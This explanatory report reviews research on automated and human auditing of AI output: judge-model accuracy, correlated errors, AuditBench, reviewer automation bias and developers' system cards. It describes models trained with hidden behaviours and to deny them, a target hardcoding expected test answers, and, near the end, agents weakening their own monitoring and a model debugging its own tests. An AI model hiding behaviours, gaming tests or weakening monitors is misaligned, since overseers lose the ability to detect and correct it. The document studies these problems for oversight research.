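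*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On a four-option question, models guessing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On one public leaderboard, the models agreed 60% of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between accurate models.

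Of these measures, only Goel's carries over to a pass-or-fail audit. A pass-or-fail question has only one wrong answer, so two judges who are both wrong always agree, and Kim's measure is always 100%. If two judges miss the same share of faults, and a tester calculates Goel's measure using only their verdicts on faulty cases, it equals the correlation ρ in the formula for how many faults both judges miss.

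Errors that models share on a benchmark can come from mistakes in the answer key rather than shared blind spots. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly will appear to make the same mistake. Questions with wrong keys make up a growing share of apparent errors as models improve, so they could account for some of the convergence in errors among accurate models.

### Auditing code, research results and data

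*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) gives more recent evidence on shared misses. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote short programs on request. Dong, an independent researcher, kept 110 that passed the tests Haiku had seen but failed a hidden set, and 150 that passed both. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as auditor, read each program and decided whether to block it without seeing the hidden tests.

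One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs on average. Eight readings together caught 30%, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each faulty program. They also flagged 16% of the correct programs. Pooling twenty readings by three groups of models raised detection to 48% and false alarms to 36%. Forty readings by six groups together missed 32 of the 110 faulty programs.

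Many of those misses may not be the auditors' fault. Two model raters examined the 57 faulty programs that the first three groups all missed, and agreed that for 44 of them the written instructions did not settle what the hidden tests required. No one reading the instructions could have been sure that those programs were wrong. However, one of the raters was the agent that ran the study, and no person checked the ratings.

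Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from Haiku's own developer, blocked only 3.6% of the faulty programs and 3.3% of the correct ones. When every objection is counted, not just those serious enough to block a program, Sonnet caught 59% of the faults and raised false alarms on 34% of the correct programs. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 35% and 19%. Sonnet noticed more problems but graded fewer of them as serious, so its low blocking rate doesn't by itself show favouritism. The two models also ran at different randomness settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a shared developer.

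Adding one sentence to the auditor's instructions, telling it to look for what the visible tests don't cover, also changed the results. In a smaller set of 56 faulty programs, the auditor flagged 25 instead of 10. The share of correct programs it flagged also seemed to rise, by about 12 percentage points, though that increase could be due to chance.

Dong then moved to scientific work. For code, the auditor read solutions to individual steps of research problems, with scientists' numerical tests as the reference. At first the task described the whole problem, and the auditor flagged 69% of correct solutions, sometimes because a single step did not solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the task around the step, false alarms fell to 36%, but detection also fell, from 88% to 73%.

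For research results, a fixed program checked that every number in a report matched the file and log it came from. It flagged all 49 reports that contained a mismatch, but none of the 25 reports whose wrong number also appeared in the log and results file. The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the number from the code. In one case it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags were correct but rested on faulty calculations.

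The data study used 280 extracts from four scientific tables, half of them with a planted fault such as mixed units or duplicated rows. A program written from the tables' documentation caught 92 of the 140 faults and raised no false alarms. The auditor caught 65 and flagged 4 clean extracts. Together they caught 112. The auditor detected, for instance, that three atoms with radii spread over 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6, but it missed every set of duplicated rows, which a program finds easily.

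The table uses these rates to show how a pass or a flag should change the confidence of someone who starts out 70% confident that the item is sound. The results row covers the auditor and the matching program together, since the auditor saw the program's findings.

| Material | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General code, eight readings | 30% | 16% | 74% | 55% |
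| Scientific code, whole-problem task | 88% | 69% | 86% | 65% |
| Scientific code, single-step task | 73% | 36% | 85% | 54% |
| Research results | 97% | 16% | 99% | 28% |
| Data, auditor and program together | 80% | 3% | 92% | 8% |

A pass on general code provides almost no evidence, while a pass on data provides as much as one from the stricter audit in the earlier example. Rewriting the scientific code task made a flag more informative but hardly changed the value of a pass. The results and data studies used small files with planted errors, so their high figures may not hold for larger or messier material.

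### Auditing agents and hidden behaviour

An auditing agent has a harder job than a model reading a finished program, because it also has to decide what to ask. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents audit 56 target models built for the purpose. Each target has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four targets, which differ in how they learned it and in how the researchers trained them not to admit it.

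The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a target until it had produced 25,000 tokens and then submitted ten guesses. A judge model counted the audit as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The team repeated this 16 times for each combination of target and tool set. With only an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The most useful extra tool had a helper model write many varied openings, let the target continue each one, and returned all the results to the agent. It raised the success rate to 58.0%. Two other tools with similar helpers reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the agent had to write the openings itself, none of these methods improved on ordinary chat.

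Tools that inspect a model's internal activity helped with some targets. One version of a target was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws, and the default agent identified this in 1 run out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, the agent saw features related to AI governance, asked about policy and identified the scepticism in 8 runs. A tool meant to make targets more honest reduced overall success to 22.3%. The targets often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false confessions.

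Agents often failed to turn good evidence into a finding. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Agents with access to summaries from Petri succeeded in only 30.9% of runs, because those that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often. The summaries did help agents identify a target that deferred to mistaken users, which they did in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri. But they identified a target with strong views on animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without Petri.

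Agents also misread evidence they had, and found it easier to check a hypothesis than to think of the right one. One target became more excitable as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents reported it as sycophancy. Another target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. An internal tool showed features related to the format of programming contests, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles.

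How a target had learned its behaviour mattered about as much as the agent's tools. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

*AuditBench* gives no false-alarm rate, because every target had something to find, the agent knew this, and nine of its ten guesses could be wrong without penalty. An auditor of a real product doesn't know whether it has a fault. On the other hand, Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same tools.

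### When the audited model can reply

In real audits, the audited party can usually respond to the findings. Krishnan's essay *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a 150-case test of this exchange in which both parties were models. The cases covered purchasing decisions, exceptions to access rules and disclosures about a model's weaknesses. In each, the audited model had some evidence for its decision but not enough to meet the policy. The auditor gave a private first verdict, the audited model usually replied, and the auditor then gave a final verdict.

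In one example, a model had passed its overall launch threshold but performed poorly for small businesses. The policy required the company to disclose such a weakness or have an approved remedy for it. The auditor correctly objected that the file showed neither. In 12% of cases, an auditor that had first objected later found compliance, sometimes with caveats, although the reply contained no new evidence. In 25 cases with no reply, no auditor wrongly found compliance.

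The comparison group, which received no reply, had no errors but only 25 cases. If its true error rate were also 12%, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing no errors. The difference is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. An instruction to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish in place of evidence reduced the error rate from 12% to 4%.

Krishnan suggests that an auditor who objects that a requirement lacks support should change the verdict only if new evidence meets the requirement, or if the auditor explicitly withdraws the requirement and explains why. Krishnan admits that this rule is strict, since a reply can legitimately point out something in the existing evidence that the auditor overlooked. All 150 cases started with too little evidence, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often replies correct an auditor who was wrong to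 object.

### Judging research proposals

Some judgements can be checked only against expert opinion, unlike code, which can be tested, or planted behaviours, which are known in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only comparisons in which the researchers reported strong confidence and the scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

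The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Humans agreed with the same labels an estimated 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and almost every model was statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite leading results on other tests. Greater general capability doesn't seem to have made models better at this kind of judgement, though the sample is too small to rank them reliably.

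The human standard is also questionable. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Discussion and filtering for confidence raised this to 68%, and requiring a clear gap in scores raised it further. The 77% figure uses one researcher's score for each proposal, so the two scores being compared often come from different people. A more usual comparison gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

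Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. This implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question, which would explain the difference, though 18 pairs are too few to be sure. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of labels for machine learning in general. It reconstructs 1,099 proposals from conference submissions and bases their labels on the peer reviewers' soundness scores.

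### Training a judge on its own scores

Expert labels are expensive, and one alternative is to let a judge model improve by grading itself. *RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can work if people keep an outside check on the process. The judge reads an answer and decides whether it meets each of several criteria. A copy of the judge then scores its reasoning from 0 to 4, and training rewards the judge for high scores. The copy changes along with the judge at every step, so the reward includes no outside verdict.

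In the first design, the copy gave yes-or-no answers in the same format as the judge. The reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70, but accuracy stayed at 73%. Training had made the model more inclined to answer yes in both roles. Like Roxanne's logbook, the reward showed steady success without measuring anything outside the model. When scores from 0 to 4 replaced the yes-or-no answers, accuracy rose from 72% to 79% over the same period of training.

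The outside check was a set of 100 prompts with labels that people had verified. The team never trained on these labels and used them only to decide when to stop, by tracking

(A + 2(1 − e)) / 3

where A is the judge's accuracy and e is the average error in the copy's scores, as a fraction of the scale. The errors count double because training compares two scores at a time, and both can be wrong. For the main model, Qwen3.5-9B from the Chinese company Alibaba, this index peaked around step 130 of 200. By then accuracy on the 100 prompts had risen from 60.8% to 73.7%.

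Training beyond that point raised accuracy on the same 100 prompts to 75.9% but made the judge worse on other measures, so a team that tracked only those prompts would have kept the worse judge. On a broader set of criteria, its score fell from 95.3% to 89.7%, below where it had started. The correlation between its ratings of summaries and people's ratings fell from 0.44 to 0.35.

The 12.9-point gain probably overstates the method's benefit, because the team chose the stopping point using the same prompts. On tests not used to make that choice, the gains were smaller but consistent, including a rise from 82.5% to 85.9% on medical answers. Two other models improved by 5.2 and 3.9 points on the 100 prompts. Using a larger, separate model as the checker worked about as well on those prompts and better on two of the other tests, but worse on medical answers. Using the same model as the checker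 was therefore not a clear handicap here, as long as people had verified enough answers to show when the self-scores stopped reflecting correctness.

### What planted faults reveal about natural ones

Planting faults lets testers compare tools on the same material. Misses are especially informative. If an agent can't find flattery that researchers trained into a model, its failure to find flattery in a new product is weak evidence that the product doesn't flatter users.

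A high detection rate is harder to generalise to natural faults. The *AuditBench* models learned their behaviours through short, narrow training, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such training changes a small and readable part of a model. A behaviour that emerges gradually from a model's main training may be more diffuse and harder to find. The gap between 51.3% and 22.2% for the same behaviours shows that detection depends heavily on a fault's origin, and nobody knows which of the planted versions a natural fault would resemble.

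Research on scientific errors also suggests that models detect planted errors more reliably than natural ones. Among the studies that Dong cites, Chelate and Heuer found that models almost always detected flaws planted in statistical scripts, though they also flagged 17% to 50% of correct scripts. Son and colleagues tested models on natural errors in research manuscripts that were serious enough to call for a published correction, and no model found more than 21.1% of them. These studies used different models and material, so they don't directly measure the difference in detection rates between planted and natural errors.

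The faults in Dong's general code were natural, since Haiku made them while trying to write correct programs. But one set of tests had already missed all of them, so the 30% detection rate describes only the faults left after the easy ones are gone. That may be the right population for assessing an auditor who comes in after automated testing, but not for estimating how many faults an auditor catches in all.

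Planted faults can't show how common faults are, because the tester chose the number. Planting them also doesn't guarantee that the remaining items are sound. In the study of research results, the auditor flagged 12 of 74 reports that Dong had built as clean, and 8 of those flags identified real defects Dong had introduced by accident. Counting those 8 as false alarms would have attributed Dong's mistakes to the auditor. If the hospital plants ten disclosures among 100 transcripts to test its judge model, staff should read every flagged transcript that has no planted disclosure, since some may contain real ones.

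## Experiments on what human reviewers add

Most experiments on machine auditors treat human verdicts as the correct answers. Others test the human reviewers by measuring what changes when a person reviews work that a machine produced or has already judged. Some reviewers find serious problems that automated tests miss, while others mostly repeat the machine's verdict or add their own mistakes.

### Code that passes its tests

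The clearest evidence that human reviewers add something comes from software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cite their scores on the benchmark. The projects have a stricter standard. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, reads each proposed change (a "pull request", or PR) and decides whether to merge it.

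METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change, but it did say that the changes had passed automated tests. If knowing this had any effect, it should have made the maintainers more lenient.

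The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR used that figure as the baseline, so a model whose changes maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

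Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as verbose code or a style that broke the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking other parts of the program or failing to solve the problem, which the tests were supposed to detect. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 to 43 points across projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only half of those that take about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

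The tests rarely rejected valid changes. Maintainers also reviewed a few changes that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one of those problems. Failing the tests was therefore good evidence that a change was bad, even though passing them was only weak evidence that it was good.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after feedback, and newer models may do better. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual tools. On the other hand, METR's adjustment assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accept 68% of good changes and a share f of bad ones, the share of changes that are really good is

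(acceptance rate − f) / (0.68 − f)

An acceptance rate of 34% implies that 50% of the changes are good if f is zero, but only 41% if f is 10%. An f above zero could therefore make the true gap larger than METR's estimate.

A smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), shows what the tests missed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests in 38% of runs. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its changes and judged none of them ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do what the task required. Staff estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a typical task. Few of these faults would show up in any test of what a program does.

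METR hid the source of each change, which matters because maintainers who knew that a model had written the code might have rejected it for that reason. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated. Some maintainers may have guessed the source anyway, since AI-written code often has a recognisable style.

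### Automation bias and the order of verdicts

Reviewers of automated audits often see the machine's verdict before they form their own. Automation bias can then lead them to accept a wrong verdict (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission).

Errors of omission are easy to miss in an audit. In the hospital example, staff who read only the flagged conversations will not find the 2 disclosures that the judge model missed. Reading every conversation helps little if the reader mostly trusts the judge. Suppose a reviewer would catch 80% of disclosures unaided but defers to the judge on nine out of ten conversations it passes. They would then catch only 8% of the disclosures that the judge missed.

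The strength of automation bias varies widely. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found none used experts on tasks from their own field. This suggests that some of the bias in laboratory studies comes from participants who have little reason to try hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

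To measure how far a verdict sways someone, researchers need to know what that person would have said without it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with people from the US Military Academy and the general public, participants identified aircraft in ten scenarios. In each, they gave an initial answer, usually saw a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, with high or low confidence, and was sometimes wrong. Including a human analyst lets researchers distinguish deference to machines from deference to any adviser.

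*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening step could change an AI judge's verdict too, even when the judge could inspect the evidence. Suppressing the influence of such claims also removed some helpful corrections. If people respond similarly, hiding an earlier verdict until reviewers have recorded their own would be better than telling them to ignore it.

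### Checking answers beyond the reviewer's knowledge

Reviewers of AI systems increasingly have to judge answers they could not have produced. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise models more capable than themselves. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026), a study led by the research company Modulo Research, tested some simple methods of this kind.

Recchia and colleagues first re-examined an encouraging 2022 result from Bowman and colleagues, who had found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, Recchia and colleagues found that longer conversations were associated with less accurate answers, and that participants did best when they did not consult the model at all. Many may have answered the questions they knew and trusted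 the model on the rest.

That strategy can produce high scores without any real checking. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers, and the model gets 75% of the remaining questions right. Together they score 40% + 60% × 75%, or 85%, even though the person caught no errors on questions they couldn't already answer. The person no longer improves the score once the model correctly answers every question they can.

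In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. They got 69% right, while the model alone got 75%. When people saw the model's best argument for each option, they got 73% right, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

The main experiment gave reviewers more time and outside sources. Each of 106 freelancers in the UK worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of Lojban, an invented language. They first recorded how likely they thought each option was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and updated their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a last estimate. This research took each person roughly 16 hours over the whole study. Half of them also received a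 list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them research whether its answer was correct.

The group with the research questions got 73% right and the group without them got 74%. None of the three outcomes the team had specified in advance differed significantly between the groups. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants who accepted all its answers would have done about as well.

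Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer on the 12 questions it got wrong. Their confidence rose less on those questions than on the others, so the research helped them distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but not enough to make them reject the wrong ones. Many treated a lack of contrary evidence as confirmation, but this is weak evidence if the search would probably have found nothing even if the answer was wrong. One participant wrote of a wrong answer, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

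GPT-4 wrote the research questions, so the model under review was helping to plan its own review, which is a mild form of circular evidence. Subject experts examined the questions it had written for its 12 wrong answers and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

These results apply to lay reviewers, simple aids and a model from 2023. Recchia and colleagues say the results reveal little about more elaborate methods, such as multi-round debate between models. Every participant also saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much better they would have done without it.

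### When people and models do better together

These results fit a much larger body of evidence. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

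The results behind this average depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. One group of researchers found both results with the same interface. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

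Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone when people had to choose between options, but not when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. Reviewing a judge model's verdicts is a choice between options. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice, as tools for human review commonly do, made no significant difference.

A company that used these results to justify removing the reviewer would first need reference labels to show that its judge model is more accurate than the reviewer, and those labels usually come from people. The results are also averages, and a reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still catch the rare failures that matter most.

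In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and reached a more hopeful view. The typical participant saw 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no information about which answers had been right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with that feedback. In those conditions, the human–AI combination outperformed whichever of the two did better alone by 0.12 standard deviations, while without feedback it fell short by 0.17. Neither figure differs clearly from zero, and the evidence that they differ from each other is tentative.

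The contrast was stronger among experiments that also explained the AI's advice. These showed a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. An explanation may be useful only to people who can learn when to believe it. No experiment randomly varied whether participants got feedback, so other differences between the studies could account for the result. Auditors usually lack feedback, because someone who approves a transcript seldom finds out that it contained a disclosure. Planted faults would be one way to provide that feedback.

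### Oversight of discriminatory recommendations

Reviewers can also bring biases unrelated to trust in machines. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI, which favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned that the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

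Despite the warning, participants followed the generic AI as much as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. Participants with the generic AI discriminated against women instead. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality bias remained.

Participants did not follow either AI very closely, although most would have earned more money by doing so. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. People who often overrule a system can evidently still pass on its bias.

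Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Their data only partly support this, because participants' stated preferences affected their choices by the same amount with either AI as with none. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarises the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

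In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, so adding even a token human role can avoid the restriction. Others require officials to have discretion, or call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

Green first argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. In experiments, automation bias has persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output. London police using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule risk scores that favour release, which increases the number of people in detention. But Green also cites a study in which staff using a child welfare screening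 tool corrected many of its errors.

The second argument is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. It reassures the public that a flawed tool is safe, and it shifts blame from the officials who chose the tool to front-line staff with little power over it. Green's main example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. Green objects that the score is pointless if it cannot affect the sentence, and that if it can, judges are left with a tool the court both praised and warned them about.

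The first argument has considerable experimental support. The second is plausible, but Green supports it with legal cases rather than measurements of how oversight rules affect public trust or blame. It still applies readily to compliance evidence. If a reviewer signs off on every result of a weak automated test, the test detects no more faults than before, but a regulator may have more confidence in it.

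Green criticizes reliance on people to review individual decisions as a machine makes them, not wider human scrutiny of a system. Under Green's alternative, before an agency could use an algorithm, it would have to justify that use in writing, provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval. A hospital that followed this rule would test its reviewers before citing their work as a safeguard.

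### What auditors kept and what they delegated

Most of this research concerns hiring, medicine, policing or general knowledge, but Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, studied people doing an AI audit. They built a system in which AI agents helped auditors test a shopping chatbot for faults such as unsafe advice or invented product details. In February 2026, 71 university students, most with no experience of this work, spent 12 minutes auditing with the agents and 12 minutes without them. About half used the agents first.

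Park and colleagues decided in advance which tasks to automate, which to share and which to leave to people. Four professionals who evaluate AI systems later examined the results.

| Task | Planned division of work | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to ask the chatbot | An agent suggests, the auditor decides | 33 auditors used only the agent's suggestions, 21 used none and 17 mixed the two |
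| Reading replies and deciding when to stop | The auditor alone | Auditors did this themselves |
| Identifying failures | A "Detector" agent flags, the auditor decides | Auditors entered the Detector's category in 96% of flagged cases |
| Writing the report | An agent drafts, the auditor edits | Auditors submitted 150 of 160 drafts unedited |
| Grouping findings across audits | An agent alone | Professionals used the groups to find individual cases |
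| Deciding which findings matter | Professionals alone | Each of the four set different priorities |

Auditors kept control of the early stages. An attack counted as successful if the auditor judged that the chatbot had failed. On average, 4.0% of an auditor's attacks succeeded without the agents, and 14.2% succeeded with them. Auditors also tried a wider range of strategies with the agents. Even the attacks they wrote themselves succeeded more often when the agents were available, perhaps because the auditors had learned from the suggestions. However, six participants said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking.

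At the later stages, the agents gave auditors finished judgements, and most auditors accepted them. One auditor said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it." Auditors rated 43% of cases as high or critical in severity with the agents and 14% without them.

The Detector flagged 275 of 310 attacks, but auditors counted only 51 of the 310 as successful, so at least 224 flagged attacks did not count as successes. The 96% match may therefore include cases where auditors left the Detector's category in place without agreeing that the chatbot had failed. Someone who later reads only the category would not know this.

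Nobody outside the process checked whether the attacks had succeeded. Some of the rise from 4.0% to 14.2% may therefore have occurred because auditors became more willing to call a reply a failure after the Detector had flagged it. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the chatbot also ran on a Gemini 2.5 model. If the Detector failed to recognize the same problems as the chatbot, auditors who copied the Detector's verdicts would have missed them too.

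The professionals had similar worries. One said the suggested attacks could become too alike, and all wanted more than a list of failures. They asked who had taken part and how current the attack methods were, and they wanted to replay a successful attack after a fix. "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents," one said, referring to agents that attack a system to find its faults. That job still requires people to judge the auditing system as much as the product.

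### Errors in human labels

Reference labels usually come from human reviewers, so reviewers' mistakes also distort measurements of machine accuracy. Suppose hospital staff label 200 transcripts, of which 20 contain a disclosure. They catch 16 of the 20 and wrongly mark 9 of the 180 that don't contain one. A judge model that made no mistakes would flag 16 of the 25 transcripts the staff had marked, so its detection rate would appear to be 64%, while a worse judge that made the same mistakes as the staff would appear to detect 100%.

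The hospital could discover this without labeling everything again. A second person could correct every wrong label by reading only the 13 transcripts on which the staff and the perfect judge disagreed. A real judge will sometimes make the same mistake as the staff, so the second reader should also check a random sample of the transcripts on which the judge and the staff agree.

Disagreement between people can also show which part of a standard is unclear. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their own projects had once merged, yet they rated about 85% of those changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. They disagreed with the earlier decisions mostly about the final details, and much less about whether a change was useful. Accept-or-reject labels alone would have hidden this. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed on only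 53% of research proposals before discussing them, and they seem to have disagreed more deeply, about what makes a proposal good. When people disagree in this way, a model's failure to match their labels is weaker evidence of a problem with the model.

### What makes a review more than a signature

A legal commentary published by Mondaq distinguishes a stated control, such as "a person reviews all AI outputs", from the mechanism that carries it out and the records that show it worked. The experiments suggest what that mechanism needs.

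Reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the machine's. Berger and colleagues note that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgements reliably outperform either alone, and a reviewer who has already seen the machine's verdict is no longer independent. Park and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that interfaces designed to make people think first can reduce overreliance on AI. The size of the benefit in an audit is unknown. Recchia and colleagues showed GPT-4's answer to everyone, and Park and colleagues gave auditors either all of the agents' help or none of it, so neither study isolates the effect of seeing a verdict first. Reviewing everything blind would take up most of the time that automation saves. A hospital could instead have staff judge a random sample of transcripts blind, including some that the AI judge passed.

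Reviewers also need the raw evidence, because someone who sees only a finished report can correct its wording but is unlikely to notice what it leaves out. A confidence score is a poor substitute for that evidence, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no benefit from showing one.

Reviewers need both time and expertise. Recchia and colleagues gave people 20 minutes per question, which was not enough for those who didn't know the subject. Experts can be just as ineffective if they have to rush. The commentary on Mondaq describes a reviewer who is allowed to reject any output but must clear several hundred items in a day. At 300 items in eight hours, the reviewer would have 96 seconds per item.

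Reviewers need practical as well as formal authority to reject. In interviews after the European experiment, the professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A reviewer whose employer rewards speed, or who sees a message only after the system has sent it, cannot prevent much harm even with full formal powers.

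Finally, an organisation has to measure disagreement to know whether the review works. The rate of disagreement alone is not enough, because reviewers may agree with a machine that is right, and frequent overrides may be mistakes. Some of the guidance that Green examined nonetheless treats constant agreement as a sign that the human role is nominal. The hospital could test whether a reviewer is checking the judge's work by taking 20 transcripts with known labels, reversing the judge's verdict on each and adding them to the reviewer's queue. A reviewer who corrects only 2 of them is mostly approving verdicts without checking them, unlike one who corrects 16.

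## What AI developers' published assessments show

AI developers run automated tests on a far larger scale than any hospital, and some describe how in public reports. A system card is a developer's report on a model's testing and risks, usually released with the model. It is a good source on how automated evaluation works in practice, because it can list the models that ran and graded the tests. It is weaker evidence that the developer's conclusions are right, since the developer chooses what to include.

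### A model that helped debug its own tests

In early 2026 Anthropic disclosed that staff under time pressure had used Claude Opus 4.6, through the company's programming tool Claude Code, to debug the software that tested that same model, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the software meant to measure its capabilities. It added that teams short of time may accept code changes they don't fully understand. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

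Anthropic gave two reasons why the risk was not significant: models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is circular to the extent that the evidence came from tests the model had helped repair, because a model able to corrupt those tests could also have hidden its motive. The first reason rests on the training method, so it avoids this problem, but it cannot rule out that Opus 4.6 was an exception.

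Both reasons address only deliberate interference. A model with no bad goals can still introduce a bug that records a failure as a pass. Staff could catch many such bugs by running the repaired tests on an older model whose scores they already knew. The disclosure doesn't mention such a check.

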